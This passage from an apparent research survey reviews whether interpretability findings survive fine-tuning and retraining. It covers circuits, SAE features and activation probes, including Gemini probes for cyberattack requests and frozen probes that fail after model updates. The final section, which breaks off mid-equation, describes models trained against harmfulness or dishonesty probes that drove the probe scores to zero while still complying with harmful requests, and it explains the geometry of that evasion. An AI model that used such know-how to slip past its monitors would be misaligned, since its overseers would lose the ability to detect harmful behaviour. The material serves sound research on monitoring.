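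The penalty is also no higher when a shared concept is listed as two features instead of one. A single feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs, each with a direction of length 1, add the same total. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both features pointing in the same direction.

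To measure how much of a supposedly new feature is already in the base model, they look for the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the base activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2.$$

The test divides a measure of how strongly a feature is present in the base model by the same measure for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two artefacts made a shared feature look chat-only. In a crosscoder for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features classed as chat-only failed the test.

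The remedy is to replace the penalty with a TopK rule applied across a whole batch of inputs. This rule doesn't push short directions to zero, and a concept listed twice takes up two places instead of one. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. They included features for questions about the model's own experiences, false statements by the user and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

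Minder and colleagues then checked whether these features affect behaviour. They added some of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's usual ones. They split the 3,176 features that the new crosscoder rated most specific to the chat model into two halves. Near the start of a reply, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the other half only 6%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its entire dictionary did. A loss of 7–8% in reconstruction should therefore not be too reassuring, because a small unexplained remainder can contain much of what fine-tuning changed.

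Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new pattern of activity. Suppose the base model has a direction for apologies, and the chat model starts using it when it declines a request. The base model's activations have no component in that direction on those requests, so a crosscoder may list "apology when declining" as a chat-only feature. With the base model's SAE, the same change would look like drift, but that SAE would also tend to represent a new concept as a mixture of drifting features. The disagreement over whether fine-tuning creates features or repurposes them therefore comes partly from the tools, and counting features with either tool won't settle it. Checking whether the base model already used each chat-only direction, and on what inputs, would help.

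### Old circuits in fine-tuned models

Circuits allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the old circuit in the fine-tuned model. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), using a task in which the model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and then completes "Box F contains the". In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's 66% accuracy when they ablated all the other heads.

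The same circuit of 72 heads also accounted for most of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on user conversations, the circuit retained 97% of the full model's accuracy. In two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, it retained 89% and 88%. One of these, Goat, was trained with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and the other by changing all the weights, so the method of fine-tuning made almost no difference. The groups of heads also kept their roles. Earlier groups worked out the position of the relevant box in the text and passed it on, and a later group used it to find the object. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into the original improved its accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had made the same steps more effective.

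Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism. That describes Vicuna well but is less complete for the arithmetic models. Goat's accuracy was 82%, a gain of 16 percentage points over the original model, while the old circuit reached 73% in Goat, a gain of 7. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on heads outside the old circuit. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads in each, including most of the original 72. The old circuit diagram would still list working heads in Goat but would omit most of the heads now involved.

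### Circuits that move

Later studies found larger changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks and extracted a circuit again and again during training. They measure change by adding up the differences in the causal effect $I$ of every connection between components:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{(i,j)} \big| I_{ij}^{\text{before}} - I_{ij}^{\text{after}} \big|.$$

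This circuit distance rose substantially in all five target tasks, much more for attention than for MLPs. It rose less when the model was already good at the task. It also increased when the model had to preserve its performance on another task whose circuit conflicted with the target task's circuit.

Circuit distance can be large even when fine-tuning has only strengthened existing connections. Suppose three connections have effects of 2, 1 and 0. If the first two strengthen to 4 and 3, the distance is 4. If the first drops to 0 and the third rises to 2, the distance is also 4, but only in this second case has a new route replaced an old one. Prakash and colleagues describe enhancement like that in the first case. Chen and colleagues report that many important components were replaced, so some of the distance reflects real movement. But circuits extracted from different samples of the same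 data also agreed less for attention than for MLPs, and this noise may account for some of the extra distance in attention.

Chen and colleagues' practical test is more convincing. Some developers locate the circuit for a task and then fine-tune only its components, freezing the rest to protect the model's other abilities. On arithmetic, they found that updating 800 components from the initial circuit worked no better than updating 800 random ones. Updating the components that mattered once the model had undergone ordinary fine-tuning worked much better. When the aim was to remove biological knowledge, the initial circuit did slightly better than random components, scoring 0.736 for successful removal compared with 0.716. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the greater stability of MLPs, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge.

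In a follow-up, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the later circuit. A model that has never learned a task has no mechanism for it, so a search before fine-tuning can only find components that happen to affect the output. They give the model a very light round of training on 1% of the data, note how each component's importance $E$ begins to change, and extrapolate:

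$$E_{\text{after}} \approx E_{\text{before}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\Delta\theta$ for the small trial change, $K$ for how far to extrapolate it, and $S$ for the rate at which importance changes with the weights. Updating only a fifth of Mistral-7B's individual weights gave 98.8% accuracy in arithmetic when the weights were chosen by this forecast, 55.8% when they were chosen by importance in the original model, and 43.8% when they were chosen at random. On a logic task, choosing by importance in the original model was slightly worse than choosing at random. These tasks have short, fixed answers, and nobody knows whether such forecasts would work for ordinary conversation.

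The strongest case of a changed mechanism comes from much heavier retraining. Dream-7B is a diffusion model that its developers converted from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares the two, along with a similar pair based on LLaMA 2. For each model and task, Kong, Lee and Jo took the 1,000 connections with the greatest estimated influence on the answer. They measured the overlap between the paired models' sets in the same way as the intersection ratio, and calculated the average layer where the influence was located.

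| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.193 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Give a year later than another | 0.290 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Countdown (combine numbers to reach a target) | 0.008 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a text | 0.225 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

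On the Mary and John task, Qwen and Dream shared about 320 of their 1,000 connections (an overlap of 0.193). Ablating these shared connections reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of other connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, the two models shared about 16 connections, and most of the influence had moved to the early layers.

Kong and colleagues argue that retraining preserves a mechanism when the text so far is enough to determine the answer, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this better than the overlap in connections does, because Qwen and Dream shared slightly more connections on the gap-filling task than on the Mary and John task. The comparison covers only problems that both models solved, about a fifth of them for Countdown. The conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way the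 model generates text all at once, so the study can't show which of these moved the computation.

### What separates the cases

How much the model must change to meet the training objective seems to matter more than whether the training counts as fine-tuning. Almost none of the old Countdown connections survived Dream's conversion from Qwen, but the base SAE remained usable up to layer 23 after Dream's later instruction tuning. The large change in Gemma v1 2B's weights fits the same pattern. The number of weights that training is allowed to change is a poorer guide. The old circuit did equally well in the two arithmetic versions of Llama-7B, even though training could change far more weights in one than in the other.

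The effect of fine-tuning also depends on whether the model could already do the task and whether its old method suits the new demands. Llama-7B could already keep track of boxes, and training on arithmetic did not require a different method. A model that has to learn a new skill, or to plan a whole sum where it used to write one number after another, is more likely to use different components. The evidence so far suggests that, within a model, attention changes more than MLPs and that reusing a dictionary is riskier in the last layers than in the middle ones, though the finding about dictionaries rests mainly on a single layer of Dream.

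Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still works, while Kong and colleagues tested whether a new search finds the same connections. These tests would give different results for the arithmetic versions of Llama-7B. The old circuit kept nearly 90% of the accuracy, but the new circuits have 175 heads, so even if they included all 72 of the old ones, the overlap would be only 72/175, or 0.41. The first result may be enough for an engineer who wants to repair the model using a known component. The second is more relevant to someone who needs to know everything that now contributes to the behaviour, and for that purpose the old circuit is out of date.

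## Do the same mechanisms persist through training and reappear in new models?

An old explanation is harder to test in a newly trained model than in a fine-tuned one. Researchers could test the old 72-head circuit in the arithmetic versions of Llama-7B because every head was still in its old place. In a newly trained model, a head's position doesn't show which old head it corresponds to. All the heads in a layer read the same input and add their outputs together, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's behaviour. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks what it means for two models to have the same circuit.

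Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond, with induction heads as the main example. Suppose "Maria Lopez" appears in a text and "Maria" appears again later. A previous-token head has recorded at "Lopez" that the preceding word was "Maria". An induction head in a later layer finds that record and copies "Lopez" to the output.

| Respect | What the claim would be | Induction heads |
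|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that do this job | Present in models of various sizes |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Development | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Similar course of development |
| Relations | The heads interact with the same kinds of component | Work together with a previous-token head |
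| Configuration | The heads occupy a corresponding region of the weights or activations | Trott cites no evidence |

Trott regards function as the minimum. The other four can vary without making the claim false, but the claim deserves more confidence if several of them match.

### Predictable timing, less predictable positions

Trott tested two of these respects, development and position, on previous-token heads. The Pythia models suit this purpose because their developers released nine random seeds of several sizes, along with copies saved during training, known as checkpoints. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 checkpoints each. The models read sentences from ten English stories, and each head received the score

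$$\frac{A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + \cdots + A_h(n,\,n-1)}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of its attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$. A head that always looked exactly one token back would score 1.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps out of 143,000, when the models had processed about 2 billion tokens. One curve, fitted to the highest-scoring head of every model at every checkpoint, explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions were less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes they tended only somewhat towards the middle layers. Scoring the heads differently changed Trott's results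 for position but not for timing.

Trott acknowledges that this was about as easy a test as possible. The job is simple and useful to any language model, and all the models had the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that they have the same effect on the output.

### Heads that change jobs during training

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that a mechanism can outlast the heads that implement it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which continues sequences such as the days of the week, stopped doing this late in training, just as a head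 in the last layer started. The model's performance on the tasks did not get worse.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues tested three steps of the Mary and John circuit separately. For each step they calculated

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads that the algorithm assigns to the step}}{\text{effect of ablating every head that could influence the step}}.$$

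Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly steady for the rest of training in every model with at least 160 million weights. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. This is good evidence that the main steps persisted, but where a ratio is near 50%, heads outside the algorithm could still have a lot of influence. The tasks were simple enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may give different results.

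Turnover among heads also occurs in models other than Pythia. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three models that each use about a billion weights at a time. Two-thirds of the final induction heads were identifiable within the first 2% of training, but the early and final sets overlapped by only about a third because many early heads dropped out. For example, if there were ten induction heads early on and six at the end, with four in common, those four would make up two-thirds of the final set but only a third of the twelve distinct heads across both sets.

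Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. Some had become attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and these no longer mattered for the task. Others had become duplicate token heads, which still mattered because detecting a repetition is part of continuing a repeated sequence. A researcher who listed only the heads with the right attention pattern would have missed them. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that in a larger model, OLMo-7B, heads often moved between specialised roles and inactivity, while heads with general roles were more stable.

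Some apparent turnover may come from the methods used to find circuits. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed even between repetitions. But connections found with tokens of one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. As a control, they ran the same tests on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected two mechanisms. A changed circuit diagram is therefore weak evidence of a changed mechanism. The finding about the name mover in Pythia-160M doesn't have this problem, because Tigges and colleagues measured that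 head's behaviour directly.

### The same model trained again

The most systematic study of whether individual heads recur is *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026). Bali and colleagues trained 26 small architectures from scratch many times, changing only the random seed. They trained 50 copies of each architecture with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two versions of GPT-2 small, which has twelve. To measure the stability of a head $h$ in one copy $m$, they compared its attention on 100 prompts with that of every head $j$ in the same layer of another copy $n$, kept the best match, and averaged over the other copies:

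$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_j\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h^{m},\, A_j^{n}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, and the bar marks an average over prompts. In an architecture with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper architectures, the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern.

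Even unrelated heads score above zero, because attention is never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. A score of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur, or that a typical head is 70% the same. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the first token have a cosine similarity of $1/n$ on a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply on longer prompts, and this effect of length may account for part of the fall.

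They also removed heads one at a time and measured the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. If this holds up, the heads most worth explaining are among the least likely to reappear. But the correlations were small and noisy, and each was computed from at most sixteen heads in a single layer.

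The effect of weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks the weights during training, is better supported. Bali and colleagues trained every architecture with the optimiser Adam and again with AdamW, which adds weight decay. AdamW made heads considerably more stable in architectures with eight or twelve layers and in those without MLPs, but made little difference in shallow ones with MLPs. Prediction quality hardly changed. Developers can therefore partly control how well an explanation carries over to the next model, at least in models of this size.

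Even where the same kind of head reappears, the number of heads involved in a task can change. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of one language model that differ only in their seed. The researchers swapped the outputs of sets of heads between prompts. Swapping one head's output reliably changed the answer in one model, but the smallest set found to do this in another had five heads. The two models were 99% and 97% accurate on the task. An engineer who had learned to control the first model through its one head would have no equivalent head to use in the second.

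### Translating directions from one model to another

Features have a different problem. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, and so are the axes of the activation space. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann trained an SAE on one seed of Pythia-70M and applied it to other seeds, where its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then ran the same text through both models and looked for the rotation that best lined up their activations:

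$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\ \lVert XR - Y \rVert^2,$$

where each row of $X$ is an activation of the new model and the same row of $Y$ is the old model's activation for the same token. After this one correction, the share of variation that the SAE explained came within 0.025 of its share on the model it was trained on.

This suggests that the two models arrange similar information in a similar way but along different axes. McCann's stronger claim, that the rotation is completely random, is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the feature directions of the two SAEs matched with an average cosine above 0.9 before any correction. With a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best matches should have been nearer 0.2. This high average may come from something other than shared features, such as training the SAEs from the same starting point.

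A rotation can't connect models with different numbers of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b.$$

They trained one such map from a smaller model $A$ to a larger model $B$, and another from $B$ to $A$, using both models' activations on the same text. A direction $v$ in $A$ becomes $vP$ in $B$. To test the maps, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations, and finished the computation in the other model.

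A linear map from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a prediction loss of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). Mapping from Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B gave a loss of 3.28, much worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A linear map evidently preserves much of what the models have in common, but it can't supply whatever the larger model computes in its early layers and the smaller one does not.

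How well a feature transfers depends on its type. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active on every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it was active on only some, such as a feature for food. Between the two GPT-2 models, structural features kept their estimated influence on the next word fairly consistently, while semantic features transferred either very well or very badly. Steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language also worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages.

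This is awkward for developers because the concepts they most want to monitor, such as deception or dangerous chemistry, are semantic. A transferred feature can also acquire a new effect. One feature in GPT-2 small helps switch off an attention head. The version transferred to GPT-2 medium also helps switch off a head, but it helps switch another one on as well.

The maps also require access to both models' activations. Chen and colleagues tested them only within model families that share a tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens. A new generation of a commercial model may have a new tokenizer, new training data and a new architecture at once.

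### Comparing two explanations without writing them down

Instead of translating parts, researchers can ask whether two models solve a task in the same way overall. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to describe that way first. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they approximate the comparison with a sample:

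1. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task. These variants should still work in the same way.
2. Measure how closely a linear map can convert one variant's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a variant of the first model is at least as close to another variant of the first model as to a variant of the second. Make the same check starting from the second model.
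4. Repeat both checks $n$ times and count the total number of times, $s$, that the answer is yes.

The score, which they call congruity, is

$$C = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the two groups of variants are indistinguishable, each check has a 50% chance of passing, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own group, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

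Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how different the algorithms were.

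On the Mary and John task, models from the same family scored highly with each other, averaging 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 across families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in their training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. A comparison between families known to share an algorithm would help separate these explanations. The test also depends on interpretation, since somebody has to find each model's circuit before making the variants. And if the alterations disturb the activations too much, two variants of one model may be no more alike than two unrelated models, which would raise the score even without a shared algorithm.

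### What a more general description gives up

Hu and colleagues suggest that an explanation may stay stable at a higher level of description while the components underneath it change. The evidence from training runs and new seeds mostly fits this. Part of the pattern, however, is a matter of logic. Let $M(A)$ be the set of networks that a description $A$ is true of. If $B$ says everything that $A$ says and adds some detail, then

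$$M(B) \subseteq M(A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\big(\text{new model} \in M(A)\big) \ \ge\ P\big(\text{new model} \in M(B)\big).$$

Removing detail from a description never makes it less likely to hold in the next model, but it can make the description less informative. At the extreme, "it outputs the right name" is true of every model that can do the task and explains nothing. Sun and Toneva describe the same trade-off, and their opposite extreme is a complete list of one network's weights, which fits only that network.

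Stability therefore counts in a description's favour only if the description could have turned out to be false. The algorithm that Tigges and colleagues tracked meets this condition, because it predicts which heads depend on which others, and the ablations could have contradicted it. But it leaves out a difference that matters in practice. Copy suppression heads lower the score of words that have already occurred. In GPT-2 small they work against the right answer on the Mary and John task, whereas in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the wrong name and so help. Tigges and colleagues emphasise what the circuits have in common, while Sun and Toneva count them as different. Predicting what happens when copy suppression heads are removed requires the more detailed description, because removing them has opposite effects in the two families.

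Describing a mechanism by how its parts relate may be a good compromise for moving between models. The description "a head that attends to the previous token, and a later head that uses its output to find what to copy" contains no head numbers, but a researcher can use it to decide what to look for and which connection to cut as a test. Trott argues that researchers would still need a vocabulary for saying how circuits agree and differ, even if automated tools could soon find circuits in each new model so quickly that nobody needed to generalise from the old one. Faster searches would also make relational descriptions more useful, since the slow part of applying one to a new model is finding the heads that fit it.

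## Does a probe keep working when the inputs or the model change?

Developers already use probes in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google now uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe costs little to run because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost.

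A working probe needs a threshold as well as a direction. For an activation $h$, the simplest kind computes the score

$$s = w^\top h + b$$

and raises an alarm when $s$ reaches a threshold $T$. The developer fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, then typically chooses $T$ so that a fixed share of harmless requests, say 1%, sets off an alarm.

Such a probe can do well in development and fail later. Its direction may track something that accompanied the property in the training examples, such as violent vocabulary. Scores on new inputs may all be a little higher or lower, so $T$ no longer gives a 1% false alarm rate. Or an update may change which direction in the model's activations represents the property.

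AUC-ROC, the usual measure of a probe, doesn't reflect problems with the threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold $T$ is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If an update adds 0.6 to the score of every harmless and harmful request, the ranking and the AUC-ROC stay the same, but false alarms rise to 4.2%.

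### Requests that only sound harmful

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe requests use the same alarming words as the unsafe ones. For example, one prompt asks how to kill a Python process and another how to kill a person. On types of prompt left out of training, probes for four base models had AUC-ROCs of 0.878 to 0.931. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so the probes had picked up more than vocabulary.

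Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts with the same models.

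A model may not use the direction that a probe finds. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues predicted errors better from variables with a known causal role.

### A short request in a very long prompt

Long prompts were a major difficulty for the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 14% of harmful short prompts and 99% of harmful long ones.

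Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal from harmful text in a long prompt. Suppose harmless tokens score −1, harmful ones score 9, and a prompt contains 200 harmful tokens. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is +1, but in one of 900,000 it is −0.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but a longer prompt gives more chances for some harmless token to score high. One probe of this kind caught every harmful long prompt but raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless long prompts.

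The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It averages over a sliding window of $w = 10$ tokens,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

and takes the highest of these averages. Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much the token should count. Ten such tokens in a row can set off the alarm however long the prompt is, while a single odd token usually has less effect.

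The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same requests. The weighted error in the table combines results from nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts | Weighted error |
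|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (learned weights, whole prompt) | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The selected probe performed nearly as well as the two larger models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave a slightly lower error of 2.38% but took 22 times as much compute. No classifier was best on every test set, and the new design helped little on conversations that become harmful over several turns.

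Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier in a cascade. It uses the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and passes requests with scores in between to a language model. Calling Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. The language model can correct the probe only on requests that are passed to it, so the cascade would miss a new kind of harmful request if the probe gave it a very low score.

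### Do SAE features make sturdier probes?

A probe built from a few readable features might be less likely to depend on accidents of the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, the researchers chose the SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on those features alone. When data was plentiful and balanced, adding these probes to the ordinary methods available to a researcher slightly reduced accuracy on average.

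The researchers changed the test inputs in eight of the tasks. They translated some, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used harder versions of two language tests. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations generally performed better on the changed inputs than the SAE probes did.

They then tested whether irrelevant features explained why the SAE probes did badly on three tasks. For each task, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their labels were. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for mentions of living rooms ranked first and one for scientific equipment ranked last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC-ROC by 0.024 in that task and by 0.052 in another, but the third task seemed to need all eight. Removing features with irrelevant labels helps a little, but a feature with the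 right label can still be unreliable if its activity changes with the inputs, for instance when the text is in another language.

### A frozen probe on an updated model

The model stayed the same in the Gemini and SAE experiments. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) froze probes for four properties in two chat models and tested them on updated versions. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the AUC-ROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning and its variants did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusal.

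The updated activations usually still contained the information, since new probes trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC-ROC. Duan also repaired the frozen probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the probes to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard for a repair was lenient (half the loss recovered, or an AUC-ROC above 0.70), but the probes for personal information returned to about 0.86, the same as before the update.

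Tsatsos found much smaller losses after heavier training. Probes from the four base models went unchanged onto each model's chat version and onto a reasoning model trained from the same base. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC-ROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Simple geometry explains part of this. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d$ between them, and

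$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 30° keeps 87% of the separation, which lowers an AUC-ROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the probes kept even more than the angle predicts.

The choice of layer may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Duan gave six layers equal weight, while Tsatsos used layers where the classes were easiest to separate. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) also chose the best layer in the old model. AUC-ROC in that layer changed by at most 0.006 across 18 comparisons of public models, but it fell by as much as 0.106 in other layers.

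Some probes stopped working as intended even though their AUC-ROC stayed stable. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it fixed afterward. In ten of the 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled. The worst increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came in the move from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. Between two chat versions of Mistral-7B, the probe's scores fell instead, and its detection rate dropped from 74% to 37%. Duan's criteria, which use only AUC-ROC, would have flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

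The remedy is simple. The developer keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them again with the updated model and chooses a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested this, false alarms returned to within 2% of the target rate. They also give a quick check for whether a new threshold is necessary, which estimates the ratio of new to old false alarms from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the harmless scores:

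$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_{\text{old}})/\sigma_{\text{old}}\big)}.$$

A ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 counts as a warning. Across many layers, this rule flagged 92% of the cases in which false alarms had doubled or halved, and gave no warning in 90% of the others.

Setting a new threshold controls only the false-alarm rate. After the worst Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. Shire and Kim tried Duan's repair, which uses regression to map new activations back to old ones. It preserved the ranking, but the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. After an update, a developer may need to correct both the probe's direction and its threshold.

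### When developers train on the probe's score

None of those updates aimed to change the probe's readings. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines a harder case, in which lowering the score is the purpose of the fine-tuning. The model writes answers, a probe for harmfulness or dishonesty scores each token's activation, and training reduces the average of

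$$\max(0,\ 1 + s),$$

which is zero once every token scores −1 or less. The researchers either froze the probe, updated it after each change to the model, or discarded it each time and trained a new one. Their main comparison is between frozen and updated probes.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the models went on complying with harmful requests. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is possible because a linear score depends on only one component of the activation. If training subtracts $c\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$ from $h$, then

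$$w^\top\!\left(h - \frac{c\,w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right) + b = s - c,$$

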